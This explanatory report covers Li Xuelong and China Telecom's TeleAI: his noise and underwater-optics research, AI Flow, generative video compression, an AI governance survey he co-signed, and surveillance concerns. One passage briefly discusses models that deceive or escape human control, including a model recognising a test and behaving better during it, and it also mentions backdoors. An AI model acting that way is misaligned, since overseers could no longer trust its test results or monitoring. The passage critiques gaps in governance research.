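# Li Xuelong of China Telecom on AI safety and "intelligent governance"

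## Who is Li Xuelong, and what is TeleAI?

Li Xuelong (李学龙, or Xuelong Li in his English-language papers) is a Chinese researcher in computer vision and optics. In 2023 he became chief technology officer and chief scientist of China Telecom, one of China's three big state-owned telephone and internet operators. He also heads the company's Institute of Artificial Intelligence, known as TeleAI, which builds AI systems and researches AI governance. The phrase "intelligent governance" (智能治理) can mean either governing AI or using AI to govern, and Li has published on both.

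### From optics to a telephone company

Li trained as an electronic engineer at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC), where he earned a bachelor's degree in 1998 and a doctorate in communication and information systems in 2002, according to the author's note to his paper *Water-Related Vision* (2024). He then worked in Britain, first as a lecturer at Ulster and from 2004 to 2009 at the University of London, where he rose to reader. In 2009 he returned to China to join the Xi'an Institute of Optics and Precision Mechanics, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and he became its deputy director in 2015. He moved to Northwestern Polytechnical University, also in Xi'an, in 2018, according to the curriculum vitae on USTC's website. He ran a laboratory of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology there from 2021 and left for China Telecom in 2023.

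Li may not have left the university completely. *Water-Related Vision*, published in April 2024, lists only his university affiliation, and its author's note describes him as still a professor there. But he submitted the paper in July 2023, so the note may have been out of date.

His honours come from computing and optics. He is a fellow of the main American societies for electrical engineering, computing and artificial intelligence, and he was elected to the informatics section of Academia Europaea in 2017, according to its *Xuelong Li* page. The USTC list of his offices also includes a seat on the executive council of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (the first for anyone from mainland China), a role as a people's congress deputy, and the chair of a Shaanxi society for "vicinagearth security", his own term for protecting the space near the Earth's surface.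 The list includes no post in AI safety or AI ethics.

### Noise that helps, and seeing through water

In *Positive-incentive Noise*, Li (2022) asked whether noise, which engineers usually try to filter out, always does harm. His first example is traffic noise, which spoils most recordings but can help a system guess the time of day, because rush hour is louder than midnight. In his other example, a nail and a lump of chewing gum are equally unwelcome on a wall, but the gum may pull out the nail.

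To make the idea exact he needed a measure of how hard a task is, and he took it from information theory, where entropy measures uncertainty. For the task of labelling an image the formula is

H(T) = −Σ p(Y|X) log p(Y|X),

where p(Y|X) is the probability that the label Y belongs to the image X, and the sum runs over all possible labels. An aerial photograph that could pass for "plane", "building" or "tree" has a high task entropy. A single object on a blank background has an entropy near zero, since only one label fits. A noise ε then counts as positive-incentive noise, or π-noise, if it lowers the uncertainty, that is, if H(T) is greater than H(T|ε). If the two are equal, the noise is "pure noise". Li added a caution: even the helpful kind does damage in excess, which is why he still calls it noise.

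Part of his evidence comes from testing three standard classifiers on five small data sets, with and without added noise. Accuracy rose with noise in fourteen of the fifteen pairings of classifier and data set, and stayed the same in the other. The largest gain, from 75.90 to 81.03 per cent, came on a set of 392 cars. Some gains were slight. For example, one classifier went from 91.35 to 91.67 per cent on a set called Balance, which is one more correct answer in 312 test cases. The noise setting also varies between pairings, so some of the improvement may come from picking whichever setting worked best. The results make it plausible that random noise can help, but they are too small to show how often it does.

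*Variational Positive-incentive Noise* (2023), a follow-up that Li co-wrote, identifies defining and computing the entropy of a task as the main difficulty, and trains a generator to produce useful noise. In one test picture, the generator put heavy noise over the flower that looked most like a butterfly, which made the real butterfly easier to recognise. *Data Augmentation of Contrastive Learning is Estimating Positive-incentive Noise* (2024) extends the idea to systems that learn without labels by comparing altered copies of the same item. It interprets the alterations as a form of helpful noise.

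The 2022 paper touches on adversarial training, an AI safety technique in which developers feed a model deliberately disturbed inputs so that it learns to withstand them. Li contrasted this with his own idea, π-noise, which is supposed to make the task easier for any model rather than harden one particular model.

His work on water is closer to the optics he did in Xi'an. Most machine vision assumes that light travels through air or a vacuum, but water covers about 71 per cent of the Earth's surface, and fog, rain and snow put it in front of cameras on land too. *Water-Related Vision* (2024) starts from the question of why the sea is blue. Water weakens a beam of light by absorbing some of it, mostly as heat, and scattering some of it off course. Seawater readily absorbs light from red to yellow, which leaves mainly blue, and it also scatters blue more strongly. Blue light at 440 nanometres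 scatters about six and a half times as much as red light at 680, according to the formula Li gives for pure seawater. Dissolved plant matter, algae and silt change the mixture from place to place, which is why coastal water often looks green or brown.

Underwater photographs therefore come out tinted, dim and low in contrast, and software built for pictures taken in air works poorly on them. Li's solution is to design the camera and the software together, based on how water affects light. His team built several cameras that work at full ocean depth, including an ultra-high-definition model called Haitong (海瞳). He presented the research as supporting the underwater branch of vicinagearth security, with uses ranging from the defence of territorial waters to rescue. In a passing remark in a long technical survey, he also said that such images can contain identities and sensitive locations,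 and that whoever processes them has to respect the law and ethical requirements.

### Why an operator runs an AI institute

China Telecom dates from September 2000, according to *China Telecom*, a case study by GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body. Its listed arm trades in Shanghai and Hong Kong. Tang Ke (2025), writing as a deputy general manager of the group in *云网融合，拥抱AI，引领智能时代*, reported that it had 417 million mobile users and 193 million broadband users by mid-2024. Slow growth might give a company of this size a reason to want a new line of business. According to the same article, mobile service revenue had reached 105.2 billion yuan but was growing at 3.6 per cent, and fixed-line and home services at 3.2 per cent.

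AI revenue is growing much faster, from a low base. In a speech on 4 December 2026, the chairman, Ke Ruiwen, said the company's revenue from "intelligent services" was more than 8 billion yuan for the year to October, up by over 70 per cent (Xin Wenhui, 2026, *中国电信柯瑞文：智云筑基 智惠新程*). Mobile service brought in about thirteen times as much in half of 2024. Ke also credited the company's internal use of AI with more than 3 billion yuan in savings and efficiency gains during 2026. The AI figures are Ke's own, and he gave them at an event where the company was promoting its services.

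A telecom operator also owns much of the infrastructure that AI runs on. *中国电信柯瑞文：星辰共生 智惠伙伴* (Ziniu News, 2026), which covers an earlier speech by Ke, reports that China Telecom has more than 900 data centres with a total power capacity of nearly 8 gigawatts. AI Flow (智传网), TeleAI's scheme for spreading AI models over devices, nearby servers and the cloud, is designed for the network that links these data centres to hundreds of millions of phones.

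China Telecom is a central state-owned enterprise, and Ke described its change from a traditional operator into a "service, technology and security" enterprise as a duty that follows from Xi Jinping's instructions to build up China's networks and science and keep its information systems secure. A private telephone company could leave large AI models to others, but for China Telecom they are partly an assignment. Its best customers are other state bodies. Wallstreetcn's *The first central enterprise AI unicorn emerges!* (2026) is close to advertising in tone, but it makes the sensible point that state-owned clients have strict security and compliance requirements, which a supplier must meet before it can sell to them.

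### The institute and the company

Two separate bodies do most of this work. TeleAI (中国电信人工智能研究院) is a research institute inside the group, with the same status as its cloud computing institute. China Telecom Artificial Intelligence Technology Co. is a subsidiary that develops and sells products. Its chairman and general manager is He Zhongjiang. *Zhongjiang He*, his speaker biography for MWC Shanghai, credits him with setting up the company and developing the Xingchen (星辰) family of models. According to the same biography, the group's vision models serve more than 100 tasks in city administration. The subsidiary therefore handles some of the practical work of using AI to govern.

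The dates come from a secondary source, Meta-Guide's *China Telecom's Digital Human Empire from Cloud to Congress*. It dates the company's founding to November 2023, with a registered capital of three billion yuan, and the institute's public unveiling to the 2024 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. It also lists more than 800 research staff for the company, which Meta-Guide places under Li's scientific leadership. There is no separate count for TeleAI, so anyone who quotes 800 as the size of Li's institute is probably confusing the two.

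The subsidiary's funding also differs. In January 2026 it announced its first capital from outside the group. Wallstreetcn lists four state-backed investors: a national AI fund, a Beijing AI fund, a fund linked to the train-maker CRRC and a fund linked to the state broadcaster CCTV.

Press reports often fail to distinguish TeleAI from the subsidiary. Wallstreetcn attributes TeleChat3, a language model whose weights anyone can download, to the subsidiary, while RCR Wireless' *China Telecom built its own AI models with home-grown hardware* attributes the same series to TeleAI. The company added to the confusion in March 2025 by holding a "TeleAI Ecosystem Future Summit" in Barcelona, where its executives presented the whole group's cloud services, data and models, according to paid content on Mobile World Live. A headline that credits "TeleAI" with a product is therefore weak evidence that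 Li's researchers made it, and even weaker evidence that Li was involved.

### Li's posts in late 2026

Two appointments in 2026 raise the question of whether Li's position has changed. In June the group made Shao Xinhua its chief engineer, a post it had gone without for years. Wu Bihui (2026), in *独家：中国电信集团总工程师由邵新华担任 时隔多年又设立这一岗位*, reported the appointment from an internal notice and guessed that the job ranks a little below deputy general manager, without a seat in the top leadership. Shao spent most of his career running provincial branches and then the group's network operations. Nothing in this account suggests he has taken over Li's job as chief technology officer, though the two roles could overlap.

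In August TeleAI itself gained two vice-presidents, Chen Yin and Zhang Chi. Chen already held that rank at the institute's Shanghai branch, according to Wu Bihui (2026), in *独家：中国电信两个产业研究院新增副院长 都是技术骨干人才*. Neither article mentions Li, and neither appointment replaces him. He is probably still head of TeleAI, chief technology officer and chief scientist, but this is inferred from the lack of a named successor. Confirming it would take a source dated to the second half of 2026.

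### One governance, three intelligences

Reports in April 2025 described the institute's research plan as "one governance plus three intelligences" (一治+三智). The slogan puns on 治 ("govern") and 智 ("intelligence"), which are both pronounced *zhì*. The "one" is AI governance. The three appear to be AI Flow, intelligent optics and AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), whose Chinese names all begin with 智.

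The institute's outside work partly fits this reading. An undated announcement, *中国船舶科学研究中心与TeleAI签署战略合作协议*, describes an agreement with the China Ship Scientific Research Center that Li signed as TeleAI's president. The agreement covers AI Flow, the optics of water, embodied intelligence (AI that controls a physical body such as a robot), and world models, which predict how surroundings will change. Li has carried his older research into the new job. The agreement does not cover AI governance, which is unsurprising in a contract about ships and underwater equipment.

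It is less clear what the governance part contains, because the slogan names a field but no projects. The most likely outline is a survey of AI governance that Li co-wrote. It divides the subject into the reliability of the model itself, the harms that arise when people use it, and the questions of rights and responsibility that only institutions and law can settle.

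## What does Li mean by governing AI and governing with AI?

Li's own answer is hard to find. Chinese-language searches turn up no transcript or detailed report of anything he said about AI safety at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in 2024, 2025 or 2026, nothing from other Chinese forums, and no article by him on the subject. English-language coverage may contain something, but without it nobody can quote Li on "intelligent safety" or say how he would define the two halves of intelligent governance, governing AI and governing with AI.

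The available sources are a slogan from Li's chairman, Ke Ruiwen, and a long paper that Li co-signed. On 18 July 2026, Ke told a China Telecom forum at WAIC that the company would hold to "AI for 安全" and "安全 for AI", according to Ziniu News. The Chinese word means both "safety" and "security". One of his examples was a software agent that works inside programmers' tools and audits their code for security holes before release. In September, the company presented the same idea at an exhibition for national cybersecurity week, under the motto "no intelligence without security, no security without intelligence". The company had one display area for AI-driven security and another for the governance of AI security, DoNews (2026) reported in *无安全不智能 无智能不安全*.

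Ke's description sounds like governing with AI and governing AI, but it is narrower. Ke was mostly talking about products that protect networks and customers. Governing with AI could also mean a city government using a model to decide which residents get an inspection or a benefit, which raises questions that a security product doesn't. Ke's description is also weak evidence of what Li thinks.

### A survey with more than sixty authors

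The most detailed statement with Li's name on it is *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI governance that first appeared in August 2025. It reviews more than 300 references and sorts the problems of AI into three layers. The group has since revised it and submitted it to *Science China Information Sciences*.

Li is the last of more than sixty authors and one of two corresponding authors. The other, Jian Zhao, is also at TeleAI. The first author did the work as an intern there, and the rest come from organizations including Tsinghua University, Imperial College London and Alibaba. A corresponding author listed last is usually the senior person responsible for a paper, so Li probably stands behind the framework, though attributing any particular sentence to him would be a guess.

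The layers start with the model and move outward. "Intrinsic security" is about whether the model itself is reliable. Hallucination is one example of unreliability, and researchers distinguish failures of factuality, such as inventing a legal citation, from failures of faithfulness, such as misreporting a document the model has been given. One remedy is to have the model estimate its own uncertainty and decline to answer when that is high. But Jiang and colleagues point out that a model that declines too often isn't much use for open-ended work.

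"Derivative security" covers harms that arise when a model meets users, data and the outside world. Language models can reproduce passages of their training data word for word, including personal information, and larger models are more prone to this. Developers can reduce the risk by removing duplicates from the data, since models memorise repeated passages more easily. They can also add noise during training, a technique called differential privacy. Unlike Li's positive-incentive noise, this noise usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

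"Ethical security" covers problems that nobody can solve by changing one model or one deployment. The survey's best example is German petrol stations, where those with competitors in their market raised their margins by 9 per cent after adopting pricing algorithms. In markets with only two stations, margins rose by 28 per cent when both adopted the software. Drivers could end up paying more without any program malfunctioning. Jiang and colleagues call for fair competition and for continuous monitoring of who gains and who loses, but the specific measures they list are mostly about jobs and regions, such as training subsidies and wage insurance. The remedies are vaguest in this layer, perhaps because most of the lead authors are engineers.

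### Why the authors think governance fails

One of the survey's three main criticisms of the field is that defences don't generalise. A defence tuned against a fixed set of attacks often weakens when the attacker adapts or switches from text to images. For example, training an image classifier on blurred and noisy pictures helps it handle blur and noise, but may do little against other kinds of disturbance.

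The next complaint is that tests can miss weaknesses in AI systems. When researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a standard set of test photographs, with new pictures of the same kind, the accuracy of many models fell by 11 to 14 per cent. Accuracy fell by 40 to 45 percentage points on ObjectNet, which shows objects from odd angles and against unusual backgrounds. Privacy tests often examine one protection at a time, although a real service combines training data, user prompts, document retrieval and model updates, any of which can leak.

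The last complaint is that the rules are fragmented. Countries differ on who is liable for harm, who owns generated content and what counts as consent. A company that follows European data protection law can't assume it also meets California's requirements.

Jiang and colleagues trace all three failures to people treating governance as an afterthought instead of as part of the design. This is the survey's main thesis, and it explains some of the failures better than others. It fits the complaint about tests well, because a team that planned for deployment from the start would have reason to test under the conditions it expected. But defences fail against new attacks largely because attackers adapt, and they would keep adapting even if designers had considered governance from the start. The thesis also doesn't explain well why Europe and California have different rules, since that difference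 comes from their having separate legislatures.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2026), a state research institute, raised similar worries in *人工智能安全治理研究报告*. It said that defences for AI are still exploratory, that testing is harder than in ordinary cybersecurity and that traditional management methods suit AI badly. The first two complaints are close to those in the survey. The third is different, since Jiang and colleagues are worried about rules that don't match each other.

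The thesis is most practical on responsibility. Jiang and colleagues want organisations to decide who is accountable for what before they deploy a system, and they list six roles.

| Role | Main duty | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Designers | Build ethics and protection against bias into the architecture | Hidden bias |
| Developers | Write secure code and keep full logs | Vulnerabilities |
| Deployers | Approve deployment and monitor the running system | Misuse in operation |
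| Users | Take due care and understand the system's limits | Relying on it too much |
| Auditors | Check the system independently | Capture and false reporting |
| Regulators | Enforce the rules and provide redress | Falling behind the technology |

Each duty should come with evidence, such as dated test results, approval records or logs, and a procedure for raising the alarm when something crosses a threshold. Otherwise everyone can blame someone else or "the algorithm". A company like China Telecom, which designs, develops and deploys its own models, fills the first three rows by itself, which makes the auditor's independence more important.

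### A cloned voice on the phone

Jiang and colleagues mention phone scams that use synthetic speech as an example of misuse in the derivative layer. They don't follow a case through the whole scheme, so here is a hypothetical one. A fraudster clones a woman's voice from a video she posted online, then phones her father and asks for money.

In the intrinsic layer, the cloning model has worked perfectly, and making it more reliable would only make the fraud more convincing. The failures are in the safeguards that should have stopped the fraud. The cloning service may have had a filter against impersonation that the fraudster got around. A detector may have missed the traces of synthesis in the recording because the cloning method was new. The remedy for both is to attack them with unfamiliar tools before release, and again as new tools appear. The detector's tests should include the poor sound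 quality of an ordinary phone call.

The fraud belongs to the derivative layer, which covers harm to people outside the system. For this layer, the survey recommends recording where content came from, disclosing that a machine made it, and having procedures to remove it. China Telecom also has a call assistant that, according to DoNews, warns customers about suspected fraud before and during a call and sends them a report afterwards. But false alarms can do harm too, because the father may hang up on his daughter if the assistant flags her real voice when she calls about a real accident.

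The ethical layer is about who owes the father anything. Logs at the cloning service could show which account made the recording, if someone required the service to keep them. If the service, the caller and the father are in three countries, it may be unclear whose rules apply.

The table of six roles is less helpful here because it works better for accidents inside an organisation than for crimes against strangers. The fraudster counts as a "user", but the main risk the table lists for users is over-reliance on the system, which doesn't describe what he did. The father has no row, since he never used the cloning tool. The network that carried the call has no row either, which is a strange omission in a paper from a telephone company. The chapter on misuse does ask industry platforms to act, but the table omits them.

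### What the survey offers on governing with AI

The fraud case already involves governing with AI, because the detector and the call assistant both use AI to deal with a harm that AI makes easier. The survey includes other tools of this kind. Some language models check whether another model generated a text. A system called Aetheria has several AI agents debate whether content is safe, then produces a report that an auditor can trace. Compliance software can gather evidence, run checks and write up the results.

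Jiang and colleagues write that such tools "can support, but not replace, legal and ethical governance". Compliance software produces material for an audit, but an institution still has to define the audit's scope, give the auditors authority and protect their independence. The closest the survey comes to a rule for governing with AI is that machines may collect and sort the evidence, but people with legal responsibility decide what to do about it.

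The rule is sensible, but it mainly concerns AI that checks other AI. Public administration is a harder case because the system there makes or shapes decisions about citizens. The survey addresses this in its discussion of governing AI, where it recommends human oversight of critical decisions, explanations that the people affected can understand, and a way to appeal to a human. On this view, a city would have to govern its own AI in these ways before using it to govern.

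### Where the layers blur

Calling ethics a kind of "security" can suggest that rights matter only when violating them threatens public order. Jiang and colleagues anticipate part of this concern. They say they don't mean to equate ethics with cybersecurity, and that they chose the word because failures to protect rights or assign responsibility can undermine the security of social and institutional systems.

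The explanation is clear, but the difficulty remains. If a hiring system rejects a qualified woman because of her sex, she has been wronged whether or not anyone protests or society becomes less stable. Justifying her rights by their contribution to stability gives a weak reason to protect her when nobody else notices. The chapter is broader than its title and includes dignity and autonomy among the things at stake. The problem is the heading, and "ethical and legal responsibility" would have described the contents better.

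The survey puts privacy and bias in the second layer, although both can begin in the training data. One of its examples is Amazon's experimental recruiting tool, which reportedly learned from past résumés to mark down applications that contained the word "women's", so the fault was in the model before it assessed any applicants. Jiang and colleagues accept that the cause may lie in the data or the model, but they sort problems by where the harm appears, and privacy leaks and discrimination affect people's lives.

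But so does a hallucinated medical diagnosis, and they put hallucination in the first layer. Their reason is that hallucination is mainly a failure of the model, however serious the consequences. One could say the same of a face-analysis system that makes more mistakes with some groups than others, and researchers can measure that difference without deploying the system. Backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, are even harder to classify, because they come up under adversarial attacks in the first layer and under privacy and bias in the second.

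China's official AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0, from 2024, instead counts bias among the risks intrinsic to AI, along with weak robustness and poor interpretability, according to a summary by the consultancy Asia Growth Partners, *AI Safety Governance Framework*. This seems the better classification for bias, because an organisation that treats bias as a deployment risk may leave the checking to the deployer, who often can't change the training data. The remedies in the survey start with more representative data and training methods that take fairness into account, which are both the developer's responsibility.

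A more serious weakness is the limited coverage of models that deceive people or escape human control. The chapters on the first two layers mention deception by models once, in a passage on how interpretability tools, which trace a model's internal workings, may help auditors look for deceptive behaviour. Loss of human control isn't one of the four topics under intrinsic security (adversarial attacks, robustness, hallucination and interpretability) or the three under derivative security (privacy, bias and misuse). The discussion of alignment, meaning training a model to act as people intend, is mostly about stopping outsiders from tricking the model into harmful answers.

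This matters for the rest of the framework, which relies heavily on tests, logs and monitoring. All of these are harder to trust if a model can recognise a test and behave better during it. Jiang and colleagues want tests that adapt to an attacker, but they usually have a human attacker in mind.

### The same words in Xi Jinping's speech

In his speech opening WAIC on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping referred to the "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险) of AI. The word translated as "secondary", 衍生, can equally mean "derivative", so the pair looks a lot like the first two layers of the survey.

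The resemblance weakens when other writers explain the terms. In *强化风险意识 确保安全可控*, a commentary published two days after the speech, the state news agency Xinhua (2026) gave technology ethics, data security and regulatory systems as examples of inherent and derived risks, without saying which was which. In the survey, ethics and regulation form their own third layer. In *智能之治*, a commentary on a Hunan news site, Fu Xinhao, Chang Le and Su Hong (2026) used three categories: risks inherent in the technology, risks in its application, and derivative risks. A cloned voice would presumably be an application risk on their list, while Jiang and colleagues would call it derivative, so matching the schemes by their terms would misplace some risks.

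The overlap is also weak evidence of who influenced whom. The survey came out eleven months before the speech, but the official framework of 2024 already had a category for intrinsic risks. Stock phrases spread quickly in Chinese public life. The day after Xi spoke, Ke Ruiwen said that China Telecom would help AI develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair" direction, and Xinhua used the same phrase in its commentary a day later. Li's group may simply have used the same vocabulary as everyone around them.

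A more practical difference may be how much each approach requires of model developers. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the conference, said that Chinese decision-makers long thought it was enough to regulate applications. China still imposes only modest requirements on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which applications run. Jiang and colleagues would go further by requiring adversarial testing of high-risk systems before deployment. They also suggest that procurement rules and certification could set minimum levels of robustness.

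Xi was more explicit about loss of control, however, than the survey is in its first two layers. Xinhua reported that he said AI must always remain under human control and called for timely measures against "loss of control" (失控). Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies noted in DigiChina that this was his first known use of the term for AI specifically; in January he had applied it to future technologies in general. She doubted that his use of the term showed concern about alignment as safety researchers abroad understand it, although the reference to "inherent" risks might point to a worry about flaws in how models work. She read an essay published in the party's main theory journal the day before the speech as a sign that the leadership was moving towards a wider idea of control, which includes preserving human judgement and power.

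Jiang and colleagues say more about control in that wider sense. They warn that people rely too much on automated decisions and hand over responsibilities they should keep, and they propose naming in advance the person who answers for each decision. That would help when an official approves whatever the machine recommends, but much less when the system hides what it is doing from the official.

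## What is vicinagearth security, and how is AI used in it?

Vicinagearth security (临地安防) is Li's term for protecting the space near the Earth's surface. The field has its own journal, *Vicinagearth*, with Li as editor-in-chief and Northwestern Polytechnical University as sponsor. According to the journal's page, the space extends from 1,000 metres below sea level to 10,000 metres above it. The journal's *Aims and scope* divide the field into low altitude, underwater and "cross-domain", which covers crossings such as the one between water and air. They list tasks including disaster rescue, underwater monitoring of ports, traffic on several levels, ecological monitoring and fish farming at sea.

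It isn't clear when Li introduced the term, but he was using it by February 2024, when he published *涉水光学* ("Water-related optics"). The paper's manuscript number suggests that he submitted it in 2022. The purposes he gave already included defending China's territorial waters, so the idea was partly military from early on.

*Vicinagearth Safety* (2024), an editorial from Beihang University, takes a broader view of the threats, covering environmental, technological and "near-ground" dangers. It calls for engineers to work with social scientists and policy experts to prevent them, and links the field to national defence, social stability and economic growth.

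Li's reason for giving this space a field of its own seems to be partly physical. His definition of water-related optics includes how light passes from one medium to another, a problem that specialists in only air or only water could easily neglect. *Integrated Sensing and Communication for Low-Altitude Security* (2026), a review of detection methods, describes the difficulties specific to low altitude. Small drones usually fly below 1,000 metres, where buildings, hills and trees block signals. Multi-rotor drones typically cruise at 10 to 50 kilometres an hour and can hover for long periods. They also reflect little radar, so long-range systems designed for larger aircraft often miss them.

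These are good reasons to study low-flying drones, but they don't explain the limits Li chose. Airliners cruise at around 10,000 metres, where these problems aren't typical, and his team's full-ocean-depth cameras can work far below the 1,000-metre depth limit. Fish farms and drone defence have little in common scientifically. The field makes more sense as a group of practical jobs in places that are hard to observe and connect.

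### How AI Flow divides the work

A camera on an offshore platform is of little use if the link to shore can't carry its pictures, a problem TeleAI's AI Flow is meant to help with. In *AI Flow at the Network Edge*, Shao and Li (2024) proposed splitting the work so that a phone, camera or drone does the light processing, a server at a nearby base station takes on heavier work that needs a quick answer, and the cloud handles jobs that need large databases or a lot of computing power.

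The models in the three places can differ in size but have matching internal representations. *AI Flow* (An, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a project that Li led, calls these "familial models". A neural network processes its input through a series of layers. A weak device can run the early layers and answer from their output, which is called early exit. If the task is difficult, the device sends its intermediate results to a server, which continues from the same layer instead of starting again.

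The team also shrinks individual layers by replacing a table of m × n weights with two thinner tables, one m × h and the other h × n, where h is smaller than m and n. The new layer has h(m + n)/mn times as many weights, which is half as many if m and n are both 4,096 and h is 1,024. The team keeps the components that matter most to the output, but the model may still lose some accuracy.

Models can also cooperate by having a small one draft text and a large one check it. Shao and Li tested this on captions for 627 photographs of vehicles, with a 2-billion-parameter model on the device and a 26-billion-parameter model on the server. Drafting four tokens (small pieces of text) at a time roughly doubled the speed. With drafts longer than 22 tokens, the system was slower than the server alone because the small model made too many mistakes. The large model corrected every mismatch, so the final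 captions were the same as its own. However, the "device" in this test had an RTX 4090, a powerful desktop graphics card, which gave it much more computing power than a phone or a roadside camera would have.

In the method that An and colleagues tested, the device sends a server numerical features of a photograph instead of the image itself. It merges similar features and compresses the result before sending it, and a model on the server uses the features to answer questions about the photograph. At equal accuracy on one test of questions about real-world scenes, this took 25 to 45 per cent less data than the WebP image format and 35 to 60 per cent less than JPEG. The device was a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots, which makes the result more relevant to cameras in the field.

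### Redrawing the video

A rescue commander wants to see the scene, even if features may be enough for a machine. *Computation-Bandwidth-Memory Trade-offs* (Fan, Weng and Li, 2026) proposes compressing video so heavily that a generative model has to recreate much of it at the receiving end. This saves bandwidth but requires the receiver to do more computing.

In *Generative Video Compression*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025) compare the method to describing a painting to an "AI painter" instead of sending a photograph of it. The sender transmits a few compressed frames, along with compact descriptions of the content and motion. The receiver generates the video from these using a diffusion model, which makes images by gradually removing noise. In some cases the team compressed video to about 0.02 per cent of its original size.

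At the same very low data rates, the new method produced much better results than HEVC, a standard video format. It scored 0.180 on a measure of visible difference from the original, where lower is better, while HEVC scored 0.278. Software that traces the outlines of objects also did better on the regenerated video, scoring 75.2 per cent compared with 57.7 per cent on the HEVC version, though it scored 87.7 per cent on the original.

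The model was also too slow for continuous live video at normal frame rates. Its faster, smaller version took 6.4 seconds to regenerate 29 frames, about one second of video, at 720p on an RTX 4090, and 2.3 seconds on an H200, a data-centre chip. At 1080p, the times were 21.5 and 6.1 seconds.

A later system tries to reduce the work by remembering what it has already drawn. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Transmission*, describe each new clip as

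v̂ₜ = G(zₜ, mₜ₋₁, sₜ₋₁),

where zₜ is the newly received data, mₜ₋₁ is a memory of earlier clips, and sₜ₋₁ is the unfinished internal work that the generator can reuse. If a camera watches the same gate all day, the sender can mostly transmit what has changed. The team also drops parts of the data on purpose during training, so that the generator learns to cope with a bad connection. When data goes missing, it fills the gap from memory and from what similar scenes usually look like.

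### From a flood drill to Gyirong

Nearly everything known about AI Flow in the field comes from China Telecom or from press reports based on its accounts. People's Daily Online (2026) reported in *“翼锋·智传网（AI Flow）应急系统”实现110Kbps带宽环境下720P实时视频稳定传输* that the system sent live 720p video over a 110-kilobit-per-second link during a flood drill in Hubei on 17 June 2026. At 25 frames a second, this would be about 0.005 bits per pixel, which matches the most extreme compression in the 2025 paper. The claimed data rate is therefore plausible, but the receiver would have needed a faster generator than the one in that paper.

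A month later, Li presented AI Flow at WAIC, where it won the top award. Qian Lifu and Hao Junhui (2026) report in *解码中国电信AI范式革命* that he said it could carry phone calls with the bandwidth of a text message and video with the bandwidth of a phone call. In his demonstration, a regenerated video looked almost the same as the original and used 3 per cent of the bandwidth. That was presumably 3 per cent of an ordinary compressed stream, since the much smaller figures in the papers are relative to uncompressed video. Qian and Hao write that the company's numbers came from real use, and they give the 110-kilobit result as an example from flood relief. They may mean the Hubei drill, which was a realistic test and not an actual disaster.

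The most serious reported use was at Gyirong, a border crossing in Tibet. A mudslide that began on the Nepalese side hit it on 26 August 2026, leaving many people dead, injured or missing. DoNews reports China Telecom as saying that AI Flow helped send information out of the disaster area in real time and that more than 1,000 emergency units now connect to the system. According to a later company account, *AI上阵，应急救援如何“智”变？* (China.com, 2026), the technology has reached all 31 mainland provinces and more than 500 counties and districts, and front-line workers have used it over 10,000 times.

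News reports from the first days describe other equipment. Gao Kang (2026) of Xinhua, in *基础电信企业着力保障西藏吉隆泥石流灾害通信生命线*, listed 14 China Telecom repair workers with three vehicles, five satellite phones and two portable satellite sets. Yang Yuhang (2026), in *科学精准研判 科技力量驰援*, described two large drones that provided phone coverage for more than 22 hours and carried over 661 calls. Neither report mentions AI Flow. Reporters could easily have missed software that ran over someone else's satellite link, so the omission is only weak evidence against the company's claim. But nobody has published how much video AI Flow carried at Gyirong, or whether it helped rescuers find anyone.

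In November, TeleAI presented the system at a public security fair in Beijing, explicitly as a tool for vicinagearth security. The new equipment is for sites without fibre or a public mobile network, including offshore oil platforms, forests, border patrols and remote pumping stations, according to NetEase (2026), in *中国电信人工智能研究院TeleAI进军安防市场*. The company says it can send 1080p video in real time over less than 100 kilobits per second. The account doesn't give a frame rate, but at 25 frames a second this would be less than half the data per pixel of the Hubei drill, and would beat the 0.01 per cent compression goal that Chen and colleagues set less than a year earlier. A lower frame rate would make the claimed bitrate easier to reach.

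### When the picture is wrong

If a generative model redraws a blurred number plate, the plate may look sharp but have the wrong digits. A guard may then trust it, whereas he would have known that he couldn't read the blurred one. This matters more in security work than in a flood, where a commander mainly needs to know whether a bridge is still standing. According to NetEase's account, the regenerated video will support warnings, remote responses and the tracing of past events, so someone may eventually use it to decide who was at a fence.

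Filling gaps from memory can also remove real events from the video. If a man walks up to the gate just as the connection drops some of the data, the generator may show an empty gate, because the gate has been empty all day and that is the most plausible picture. Chen and colleagues partly address this by giving the most important data priority on the network. They also acknowledge that they aim for video that looks right and remains useful, not an exact copy. They cite Li's positive-incentive noise in support of judging errors by their effect on the task. That is reasonable if the task is known in advance, but investigators often discover only later which detail they needed.

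One safeguard, proposed by researchers outside TeleAI in *Toward Generative Video Communication* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), is to send some conventionally encoded pictures alongside the generated video. An operator could then compare the two, though the extra pictures would use some bandwidth. Keeping the original recording at the camera would be even better for evidence. According to Qian and Hao, however, AI Flow's storage feature keeps only the extracted tokens and regenerates the video on demand, which cuts storage to a fourteenth. If the operator deletes the original, there is nothing left to check the regenerated video against.

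### More places to watch

Cheap transmission and storage also make surveillance easier. Poor connections used to limit what anyone could do with a camera on a remote path, and storage costs limited how long they kept the footage. If recordings take up a fourteenth of the space, an operator could keep them fourteen times as long for the same money.

The papers treat surveillance as an ordinary application. An and colleagues describe a drone and a ground robot that monitor an area together. Shao and Li give re-identification (recognising the same person or object in different images) as an example of a task for the cloud. Sending features instead of full pictures does little for privacy if the receiver can still use them to recognise people or reconstruct their faces.

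Shao and Li acknowledge that they put efficiency first and left security and privacy to later work, for which they suggest encryption and differential privacy. These could help protect the data from outsiders, but they wouldn't settle whether the operator should be filming at all, how long it may keep the footage or how someone could complain. These concerns are weaker for an unmanned pumping station, where there may be few people to film, than for a border or a city street.

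### Scam calls and false alarms

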